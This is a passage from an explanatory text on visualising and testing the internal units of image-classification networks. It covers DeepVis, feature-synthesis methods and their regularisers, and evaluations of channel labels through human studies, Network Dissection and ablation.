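If later layers really are local, a new model trained on top of conv4 or conv5 might need to combine only a few channels to detect something important. Yosinski and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging such a model to use few connections.

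The evidence for locality is only suggestive. People notice the channels they can name, and the paper acknowledges that not all features correspond to natural parts of objects. Finding a channel that responds to faces also doesn't show that the network represents faces only there, because other channels might carry the same information in a form that is harder to recognise. The paper calls for more study of whether representations are local or distributed.

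The network's output was also surprising. For photographs from Flickr or Google Images, the network often gave the correct class a probability near 1. For webcam images, there was often no correct class to choose, because the 1000 classes leave out most common household objects. Yosinski and colleagues expected the probabilities to be low and to stay the same as long as the scene did. They were low, but they kept changing, often because of webcam noise alone.

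Softmax can explain part of this sensitivity. If two classes are tied and noise raises one score by 1, that class's probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.73. If the class already leads by 10, the same noise changes its probability by less than 0.0001. But softmax can't explain all of it, because fc6 and fc7 come before softmax and were also sensitive to small changes. Much of the computation in lower layers was steadier, and detectors in conv5 kept responding to their objects. When computing an attribution map from a webcam picture, it helps to save a single frame, because the top class may be different a moment later.

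Most of these findings come only from Yosinski and colleagues looking at the displays and describing what they saw. They do not report how often channel 151 is active when no face is in view, how often it misses a face, or what proportion of conv5 channels have a recognisable subject. They also did not switch channel 151 off to see whether any class score changed. The examples are good evidence that channel 151 responds to faces, but calling it the network's face detector would require those measurements.

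### The toolbox today

DeepVis is now hard to recommend as software. It requires a modified branch of Caffe that the user has to compile. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code last changed on 13 January 2020. When the site last updated its statistics, in February 2024, the project had 931 forks (copies that other people can develop separately) and 95 open issues.

The documentation describes some ways to avoid the installation. John Moeller packaged the toolbox in a Docker container, which bundles a program with the software it depends on. DeepVis can also run on a rented Amazon server, but more slowly and without a webcam. The toolbox's scripts can download two other networks, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, but not their precomputed pictures, so the last three panes stay empty until the user generates the pictures.

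*Deep Visualization Toolbox*, Arik Poznanski's improved fork of DeepVis, has been tested on networks from LeNet to ResNet, according to its documentation. It also accepts folders and lists of images, including lists for Siamese networks, which compare two inputs.

For a new project, most people would start with a library that reads activations from a modern network. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers, names TransformerLens, NNsight and Prisma as standard tools. They use hooks, which are small functions that the user attaches to a layer. Whenever the network runs, the library passes the layer's activations to the attached function.

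With hooks, one can rebuild much of a DeepVis session in a few steps:

1. Attach a hook to the layer of interest and run a picture through the network.
2. Draw each channel's activations as a small grey image.
3. Choose a channel and compute the gradient of its strongest activation with respect to the pixels.
4. Run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the strongest ones for that channel.
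5. Try new pictures that could refute the resulting guess.

For a vision transformer, the channels come from the patch tokens, as they do for Grad-CAM. The resulting grid is harder to interpret than in DeepVis because attention mixes information between patches, so a bright patch in a late layer may reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

*Prisma* (2025) adapts these techniques to networks for images and video. It also provides more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders for CLIP and DINO, two widely used families of vision transformer. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features from a long learned list, only some of which are active at a time.

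Each autoencoder feature is meant to respond to one kind of thing, unlike a polysemantic node, which responds strongly to several unrelated things. *Prisma* reports that autoencoders for images are much denser than those for language, meaning that more features are active at once. So a user may still have many features to inspect for a single photograph.

### Other viewers

Several other programs display the inside of a network, but they serve different purposes. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews et al., 2017) describes a tool developed with more than 15 researchers and engineers at Facebook. It works with text and numerical data as well as images. Its main display is a table with one column per node. A row can be a single example or the average over a user-defined group, such as all questions containing the word "where".

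Such averages could reveal responses that don't appear in the top nine images. Suppose one channel's activations are 90 and 70 for two photographs of dogs, 45 and 35 for two of flowers, and 2 and 0 for two of cars. The two highest activations are both for dogs, but the group averages of 80, 40 and 1 show that the channel also responds to flowers. The calculation takes about as long as testing the model on the same data.

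Averages can also hide differences between individual examples. A channel with an activation of 40 for one flower photograph in ten and 0 for the rest has the same average as a channel with an activation of 4 for all of them. ActiVis helps with this by making it easy to compare a group average with individual examples, but the user still has to think of flowers as a group.

*CNN EXPLAINER* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents a teaching tool that runs in a web browser. Its tiny network has ten classes, such as "espresso" and "school bus". When a student clicks on a channel, an animation slides the filter across the layer below and shows the numbers in the weighted sum. DeepVis shows the resulting activations without this arithmetic.

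But CNN Explainer shows only the forward pass. Its designers left out backpropagation for the time being because it would have needed a different kind of display. The tool therefore shows how a network computes an activation, but doesn't provide attribution or search for images that activate a node.

Microscope, which OpenAI announced in April 2020, is closest to the precomputed half of DeepVis. The website has pictures of every significant layer and node in eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). They include synthesised images, strongly activating photographs and plots of how nodes respond to families of artificial images (InfoQ, 2020). Users can't hold an object up to a camera, but they don't have to compute the pictures themselves, which can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor for a whole network.

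Microscope also gives each node its own web address. If a researcher claims that one node in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, others can open all three nodes and compare the pictures. The pictures alone can't confirm that the nodes work together, since that depends on the weights between them. For this, *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, recommends the Weight Explorer, though it describes the tool as "somewhat janky". The Weight Explorer displays the weights between nodes in neighbouring layers of Inception.

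Most newer viewers have fewer functions than DeepVis. *conv2d0 · Channel 0* is a page from a viewer for Inception V1. For each node, the viewer shows a synthesised image, the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the node most, and the region of each photograph responsible. The page describes these images as evidence, not as definitive labels for nodes. ml4a's *Convnet Viewer* keeps the webcam and the layer display but has no other functions.

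Two tools from 2026 are interactive but work with simpler networks. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) includes a program for exploring activation patterns, demonstrated on handwritten digits. The program's maps mark the regions of an image that raise or lower a node's activation.

*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) shows activations and weights changing during training, but only for fully connected networks. In a study with 31 participants, it received the highest usability score of seven tools, and more than 70% of participants said it made training seem substantially more transparent. These results measure participants' impressions, so they don't show whether they understood the network any better.

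None of these newer tools seems to combine a live camera, backward signals, training images and synthesised images for current networks. A user can reproduce the first three with hooks and a collection of photographs. Synthesised images take more work, because following the gradient alone usually produces an unrecognisable picture.

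## Synthesising the input that a node prefers

DeepVis's synthesised images come from gradient ascent. A program starts with an image, then repeats two steps: it computes the gradient of the node's activation with respect to the pixels, and it adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this technique activation maximisation. They also considered collecting the data examples that activate a node most, but then one has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common. Searching the space of all possible images avoids this, but the search needs a limit. If a node computes a weighted sum of pixels, doubling the image doubles the sum, so there is no best image. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the image's overall size:

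*x*\* = arg max *a<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ.

Here *a<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the activation of node *i*, ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is the average of ‖*x*‖ over the data set. After each step they rescaled the image so that ‖*x*‖ = ρ. For a first-layer node, the solution is the node's filter, scaled up or down. Deeper nodes have no such formula, and the search may stop at a local maximum, where no small change raises the activation although a better image exists elsewhere.

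Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet network. Instead of fixing the image's size, they subtracted a penalty for it:

arg max *S<sub>c</sub>*(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖².

They started from an image of zeros and added the training average back to display the result. When they maximised probabilities instead of scores, the images were less clear.

Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation on the image:

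*x* ← *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + η ∂*a<sub>i</sub>*/∂*x*).

The program takes a step of size η along the gradient and then applies a regulariser, *r*<sub>θ</sub>, which makes the image slightly more like what the researchers expect of a picture (their prior). An operation like *r*<sub>θ</sub> is more flexible than a penalty because it can change the image in ways that don't correspond to the gradient of any penalty.

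### Why plain ascent produces fine patterns

Without a regulariser, gradient ascent raises the activation but usually produces extreme pixel values and fine, repetitive patterns. These patterns are related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. The patterns show some of what activates the node, but not what it responds to in ordinary photographs.

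*Feature Visualization* attributes part of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling, which each leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. This pattern appears only once in a saliency map, but each step of gradient ascent can add more of it to the image.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. Some conv1 filters detect coarse edges and others detect fine ones. Over ImageNet's validation photographs, the five coarsest edge filters had an average activation of 90 and the five finest 5.4, probably because photographs contain more coarse contrast than fine. For a conv2 node to use both kinds equally, its weight for a fine filter must be about 17 times its weight for a coarse one, since 5.4 × 17 is roughly 90. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so the rate for the fine filter is also about 17 times as large, and ascent adds mostly fine detail.

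This explanation assumes that conv2's weights compensate in this way and that a filter's average activation is typical of its behaviour. The compensation would have to be learned in training, but Muzellec and colleagues found that pooling added high frequencies to the gradient even in an untrained network, so it is probably at most part of the cause.

### The four DeepVis regularisers

Each of the four regularisers targets a different fault. An image of four grey pixels is enough to show how three of them work, with a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.3:

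| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | 1 | −2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After the gradient step | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| After decay | 0.21 | −0.84 | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| Size of value times gradient | 0.21 | 1.68 | 0.0042 | 0 |

Decay multiplies every pixel by a factor of 1 − θ<sub>decay</sub>, here 0.7, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. If a pixel's gradient stayed constant, its value would settle at about 2.3 times the change the gradient makes in one step. With a decay of 0.0001, the limit would be about 10,000 times that change, so such a weak decay restrains only very large values.

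Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which suppresses fine patterns. A blur with a width of one pixel leaves about 95% of a ripple that repeats every 20 pixels, but only about 1% of one that alternates from pixel to pixel. Blurring also weakens genuine edges. It takes more computation than the other operations, so the program has the option of applying it only once every few steps. This changes the result little, because one wider blur can replace several narrow ones. For example, four blurs of width 1 equal one of width 2.

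After decay and blur, the image still has some pattern everywhere, because almost every pixel can raise the activation a little. Norm clipping removes the faint parts. It computes the combined size (the norm) of each pixel's red, green and blue values, then sets pixels with norms below a chosen percentile to zero. If only one of the four pixels in the example is removed, it is the third, which has the smallest norm (0.042).

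Contribution clipping instead removes the pixels that seem to matter least to the node. The program estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the gradient by the input, summing over the three colours and taking the absolute value. With the gradient held fixed, the fourth pixel has a contribution of zero, so the program removes it even though it is the second largest. If its gradient is zero because of saturation, the node may still need that pixel, and removing it would lower the activation.

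### Four settings out of 300

The regularisers work better together than separately, but they can also ruin the image if they are too strong. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and chose four combinations that complemented each other:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | none | 0.3 | 0.0001 | none |
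| Blur width in pixels | 0.5 | no blur | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Steps between blurs | 4 | no blur | 4 | 4 |
| Norm clipping, percentile | 50 | 20 | none | none |
| Contribution clipping, percentile | none | none | none | 90 |

For the "gorilla" class, the first combination shows a few important regions on an empty background. The second has no blur and shows fine patterns. The third shows coarser patterns, and Yosinski and colleagues consider it the best single choice. The fourth sets 90% of the pixels to zero each time the program applies it.

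All four combinations show the same node, so the differences between the images come from the regularisers. A sparse image from the first combination is therefore no evidence that the node ignores backgrounds. People also chose the settings because they gave recognisable images, so getting such images is weak evidence that the network processes images as people do.

The selection is less of a problem for class nodes, because we can check the images against their labels. Yosinski and colleagues report that one can nearly always guess the class from a set of these images. A hidden node has no label to compare with, and settings that work well for the gorilla class may hide what the node responds to. Yosinski and colleagues hand-picked their main examples of hidden nodes, but they also published an image for every channel of all five convolutional layers, so readers can look for less convincing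 cases.

Some of the structure clearly comes from the network. The images for beetle classes contain structure that spans more than 100 pixels, while the regularisers only shrink, blur or erase pixels and contain no information about where a beetle's legs belong. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the network had learned more about object shapes than earlier, noisier images suggested, and that stronger priors might reveal more of what it had learned.

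### Transformations, frequencies and DeepDream

The result also depends on what the program maximises. *Feature Visualization* lists several options, including one node at one position, a whole channel, a class score and a whole layer. DeepDream, which Google released in 2015, uses a whole layer. It became popular for filling photographs with animals and eyes. The program usually starts from a photograph and maximises the sum of the layer's squared activations. The gradient of a squared activation is twice the activation times the activation's own gradient, so a node with an activation of 3 gets three times the weight of a node with an activation of 1. DeepDream therefore amplifies whatever the layer already responds to in the photograph. The resulting picture gives an impression of the whole layer, but doesn't show which node produced which part.

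To suppress fine patterns without blurring edges, *Feature Visualization* randomly transforms the image before each gradient step. The program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. Stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel invert when the image shifts by one pixel. If they raise the activation only at one exact position, the gradients from different shifts cancel. An object 100 pixels wide changes far less, so its gradients mostly add up. The method assumes that small movements don't change what the node prefers, so it hides any dependence on exact positions.

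*Feature Visualization* also represents the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine (a Fourier representation), and the program adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. Photographs have much stronger coarse waves than fine ones, so the program scales the waves to give all frequencies equal energy in its own units. Suppose one unit of a coarse wave changes the image ten times as much as one unit of a fine wave. If the gradients in the image are equal, the gradient for the coarse wave's strength is ten times as large, so a gradient step changes that strength by ten times as many units. Each unit also has ten times the effect on the image, so the step changes the coarse wave 100 times as much. A similar rescaling, based on the training images, removes the correlation between colours.

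The change of units alters the path that gradient ascent takes, and therefore which local maximum the program reaches. It doesn't rule out any image or affect which images activate the node most. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. The change still seems to reduce fine patterns when the other regularisers are off.

The same article arranges the methods on a scale from ascent without regularisation to real photographs. Unregularised ascent reflects only the network, but it produces images unlike any the network will receive in use. Real photographs may contain things that merely accompany what the node responds to. Stronger priors move the result towards the photographs.

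These simple priors are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. It applies them to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single nodes.

### Learned image generators

A much stronger prior is a second network that can generate only realistic images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the fc6 activations of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. To make the generator's images more realistic, its training also included a third network trained to distinguish the reconstructions from real photographs.

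The generator *G* takes a code *y*, a list of numbers like the activations of fc6, and draws an image *G*(*y*). With both networks fixed, the program changes only the code:

*y*\* = arg max *a<sub>i</sub>*(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖.

The gradient passes from the chosen node back to the image and on through the generator to the code. The program limits each number in the code to a range based on the codes of real photographs. Generators that took codes from convolutional layers tended to produce repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each number in such a code affects only a small area, so nothing coordinates the whole picture.

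The images look almost like photographs, which makes it hard to know whether their realism comes from the node or the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks, each on the 1000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1000 altered copies of them. They cut the copied images into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, swapped the colours for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They used the same generator for all three networks. The nodes for ordinary classes still gave coherent images, while the nodes for altered classes gave cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurred details. The generator therefore doesn't impose coherence or natural colours on every node.

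They also investigated why some classes, such as "school bus", produced fragments instead of a whole object. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed a bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. When they moved the standard views into a separate class and trained a new network, the node for that class produced a complete bus with wheels and windows. So the fragments came from the variety of the training photographs, not from a fault in the generator.

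The generator does influence other results. It draws the faces of people and animals badly, which is a serious limitation when studying a node that responds to faces, such as DeepVis's channel 151. An unclear face could mean that the node has no clear preference or that the generator cannot draw what the node prefers. Image quality also fell when Nguyen and colleagues applied the generator to GoogLeNet, and fell further with ResNet, although ResNet classifies photographs very accurately. This may be because the generator was trained on CaffeNet, or because the other networks are deeper, which may weaken the gradient.

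They also chose their settings for image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its node and how recognisable it was. An image's realism therefore doesn't indicate how well it represents the node's preferences.

Synthesised images are most useful when they suggest a claim that researchers can test without them. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised videos for a network that recognises human activities and noticed that successive frames did not join smoothly. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's decision hardly changed. This shows that the network's decisions depend little on the order of frames, and because the test used a real video, the result cannot be an artefact of the generator.

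### Priors for deeper networks

Frequency-space ascent works well for older networks but fails for many newer ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to synthesise ten images for each ImageNet class. The images contained far more fine detail than photographs do, despite the rescaling of frequencies. The researchers did not see this excess detail with older networks such as VGG.

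MACO represents an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). People recognise an image mostly by its phases. For example, a single bright dot and a field of random noise can have the same magnitudes and differ only in phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their ImageNet averages and changes only the phases. It needs two random alterations, cropping and added noise, but no penalty.

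This prior is much weaker than a generator because it contains no information about objects, but it gives every node's image the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. MACO therefore cannot produce an image of only fine stripes, even for a node that responds to nothing else. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural mixture to reveal some of what a model uses, including misleading cues.

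Making the images more realistic lowered their class scores. For a vision transformer called FlexiViT, MACO's images had an average class score of about 5. Without the random crops and noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. For the earlier Fourier method, leaving out the transformations raised the score from 3.2 to 12.4. "Preferred" therefore doesn't simply mean "most activating". A preferred-input image is the best image the program found among those its prior favours, so its caption should name the prior.

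*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the synthesised image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of chosen reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. For each channel, the program sorts both sets of activations and compares them in order. If the synthesised image gives 5, 1 and 3 and the reference gives 2, 9 and 4, the sorted lists are 1, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 9. The mean squared difference is (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6, and the program changes the image to reduce it. This discourages endless repetition of one pattern, which would produce too many high activations.

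For a hidden node, the references are the training patches that activate it most. These may share a background, such as grass behind animals, so Görgün and colleagues weight the activations by their relevance to the node. They compute this relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation. The weighting may remove the grass, but it can't add anything that the references lack. If a channel's top images all show dog faces, the method would produce a dog face, even if the channel also responds to flowers.

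For a class node, the references are random photographs with that label. In the basic version, the objective doesn't include the class score, so the result shows how the network's layers represent typical photographs of the class and doesn't directly show what raises the score. This may partly explain why the images are clear, and it makes them weaker evidence about that node.

*DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. It adjusts a text prompt until the resulting image strongly activates the chosen node, while the generator and the classifier stay fixed. The prompt offers a description, but Stable Diffusion fills in whatever usually accompanies those words. If the prompt produces a dog on a lawn, the node may respond to the dog, the lawn or some texture that the generator adds.

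Neuroscientists have the same problem with real neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) turns verbal guesses about neurons in a monkey's visual system into prompts and checks whether the generated images change the neurons' activity as predicted. The researchers shift, rotate and scale each image to suit the neuron. This could raise the response by itself, so they treat randomly chosen photographs the same way as a control. A similar control for artificial nodes would compare images from the chosen prompt with images that the same generator draws from unrelated prompts. If both sets activate the node equally, the prompt does not explain what the node prefers.

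### Why one picture is not enough

A single ascent produces only one image, even if the node responds to several things. Suppose a node's activation is the larger of *p*, the amount of dog face in the image, and *q*, the amount of flower. If the ascent starts at *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, the gradient is 1 for *p* and 0 for *q*, so the program adds only dog face. If *q* is larger at the start, the program adds only flower.

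Erhan and colleagues started the search from nine random images for each node, and most runs led to roughly the same pattern with nearly the same activation. But their networks worked on handwritten digits and patches of 12 by 12 pixels. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and an input of 227 by 227 pixels allows far more variety.

DeepVis shows nine synthesised images for each channel because different starting points can lead to different images. Yosinski and colleagues saw more variation in higher layers, with a large jump from conv5 to fc6. Nine runs may still not be enough to show all of it. If one start in ten leads to flowers, there is about a 39% chance that none of the nine runs will produce them.

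To get more variety, one can start from different kinds of training photographs, or synthesise several images together with an objective that favours differences between them. *Feature Visualization* does the latter with a diversity term, which lowers the objective when the images have similar combinations of active channels. For example, one GoogLeNet node at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because its image showed eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. The photographs that activated the node supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

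For another node, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars. This suggests that the node is polysemantic, which a single run would have hidden. But rewarding differences between the images can also introduce objects unrelated to the node, such as stray eyes. If an object appears in only one image, it is therefore worth testing the node on real photographs of that object, with and without the rest of the scene.

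## Testing what a visualisation says about a node

The nine strongest photographs for channel 151 in DeepVis suggest that the channel detects faces. They cannot also confirm it, because the claim came from them. A test needs new evidence, and there are four places to look for it:

1. Someone who knows the claim should be able to predict which new images activate the channel.
2. Faces should explain the channel's moderate activations as well as its highest ones.
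3. In photographs where people have outlined the faces, the channel should be active mainly inside the outlines.
4. Setting the channel to zero should change the outputs that depend on faces and leave most others alone.

Most of the studies that apply these tests treat a whole channel as one node and use its average or highest activation.

### Predicting activations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can predict the activations of channels in GoogLeNet. Each participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated a channel very strongly; the other activated it very weakly. As a guide, they also saw nine images that strongly activate the channel and nine that activate it least. These reference images were either photographs or images synthesised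 with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any guidance, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people.

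So synthesised images do contain information about a channel, but photographs contain more. The task may favour photographs, because participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by saying that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. However, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a channel responds to. Synthesised images are supposed to separate them.

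In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this supposed advantage. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of it. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

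Participants were right 67% of the time when guided by synthesised images, about as often when guided by photographs, and 60% of the time with no guidance. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. The two first authors, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the other participants.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. In the patch task, people reach 67% accuracy with synthesised images and 60% without them, so the images would have a utility of about 7 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 in the task with whole photographs.

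### Beyond the strongest activations

Channels are easiest to understand at their most extreme activations. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with whole photographs, using nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. With photographs as guidance, participants scored about 80% for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made channels easier to interpret, and channels in the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret than those in GoogLeNet.

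The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. Participants had to recognise a photograph from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the one with the highest activation. Such a photograph still activates the channel more strongly than 99% of the others, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthesised images it was close to chance. The guidance was the same as before, so images that explain a channel's maximum explain much less about its ordinary strong responses.

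Zimmermann and colleagues consider this a fair test because each channel's activations formed one smooth distribution, with no separate group at the top. But a smooth distribution doesn't show that one kind of thing causes all the activations. Dog faces could produce the highest values and flowers the moderate ones, as in conv5 channel 2, with no gap between the two ranges.

For channel 151, one could rank a large set of new photographs by how strongly they activate the channel, then draw 50 at random from the top 1%, 50 from the next 9% and 50 from the rest. Someone who cannot see the activations then marks which photographs contain a face. If 95% of the first group contain a face but only 20% of the second do, "face detector" describes the channel well only at its highest activations.

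Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 channels with people would cost about $25,000, so researchers often use language models instead. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model writes a description from a feature's activations and the description is then scored on a prediction task.

### Scoring a node against labelled concepts

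Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare channels with concepts that have already been labelled. Their data set, Broden, has labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The method has four steps:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the channel's activations.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
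3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its photograph and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are in both the marked area and the concept by the number that are in at least one of them.

The result is called intersection over union (IoU). If *M* is the marked area and *L* the labelled area, both counted over the whole data set, then

IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|.

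Suppose a channel's marked area has 500 pixels, dogs cover 1,200 pixels and the two overlap in 200. The score for "dog" is 200/(500 + 1,200 − 200) = 0.13. If flowers cover 900 pixels and overlap with the marked area in 100, the score for "flower" is 100/1,300 = 0.08. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, so this one qualifies for both concepts. But their analysis keeps only the highest-scoring label, "dog", so readers need the full list of scores to see what else the channel responds to.

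The threshold in step 2 limits how high a score can be, so a cut-off of 0.04 is not as low as it seems. If a concept covers 10% of the total area and the channel's marked area covers 0.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.05, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. A low score may therefore mean something quite different for a large object than for a small one.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. For conv1, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns, and 82% of the human descriptions. The raters saw only the most strongly activated regions, so they could not have noticed if a label failed at lower activations.

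*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. It also objects that an overlap score doesn't show whether the network uses the channel to represent the concept.

A label becomes more convincing if it also holds for new images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 types of scene, such as "runway" and "ski resort". The network had no label for airplanes, yet channel 150 of its last convolutional layer matched them with an IoU of 0.09. The researchers then tested the channel on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. A threshold on the channel's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average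 of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, so guessing gives 50%.

That is good evidence that the channel responds to airplanes, but calling it an airplane detector would still overstate the evidence. Suppose that both accuracies are 85.6%, so that 14.4% of the other photographs exceed the threshold. Because only two of ImageNet's 1000 classes are airplanes, only about one in 85 of the photographs above the threshold would show an airplane in a typical mixture of ImageNet photographs.

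### Switching nodes off

A node can respond reliably to something without affecting the network's answer. Ablation tests its effect by setting its activation to zero and running the network again. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether nodes that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a node's class selectivity as

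(μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>)/(μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>),

where μ<sub>max</sub> is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average for all other classes. A node with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5. A node that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity barely correlated with the damage that ablation caused (0.095). In networks for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Researchers at DeepMind (2018) concluded that individual nodes may be much less important than they first appear. This was awkward for node visualisation, since the easiest nodes to describe seemed to matter no more than the rest.

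Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy over all classes hides the damage. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, they ablated a conv5 channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and for "bedroom" by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points.

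More than half of the conv5 channels caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. With so many classes, the worst drop will look large partly by chance. But in the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, the classes with the largest drops matched what the channel's top images showed, which chance would not explain. They also confirmed that selectivity predicts the effect on overall accuracy poorly, but predicts the largest drop in a single class quite well.

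Bau and colleagues went further in 2020 by ablating groups of channels. They ranked the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much "ski resort" accuracy fell when they removed each one. The four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing these four lowered the accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger groups gave these results:

| Channels removed | "Ski resort" against other scenes | All 365 classes |
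|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

They ranked the channels on the training images and measured accuracy on different images, so the result isn't an artefact of how they selected the channels. The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels left its accuracy at 53.0%, close to guessing.

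Even so, networks can learn to classify images without selective nodes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss that penalised class selectivity. In one network, this reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by only around 2%. In another, a milder reduction improved accuracy by more than 2%. Ablation instead tests whether existing networks rely on the selective nodes they have, and shows that some do.

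Class selectivity is also a poor measure of how clearly a node represents a concept. Channel 151 may respond to faces in photographs from many classes, such as musical instruments and sports equipment. The channel could then have low class selectivity even if it detected faces perfectly.

Leavitt and Morcos also warn that ablation can miss a node's role if other nodes detect the same thing. If two channels detect beds, removing either one may barely change the "bedroom" score, even though removing both would sharply lower it. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

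The effect of removing a node also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a node at its average activation harmed performance more than setting it to zero. To test channel 151's effect on "Egyptian cat", one could set all 169 of its nodes to zero, record the change in the score over many cat photographs, and repeat this with other conv5 channels that are about as active. If zeroing channel 151 lowers the score no more than zeroing the others does, its response to cats' faces has no special importance for the class.

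### Whether synthesised images follow the same path

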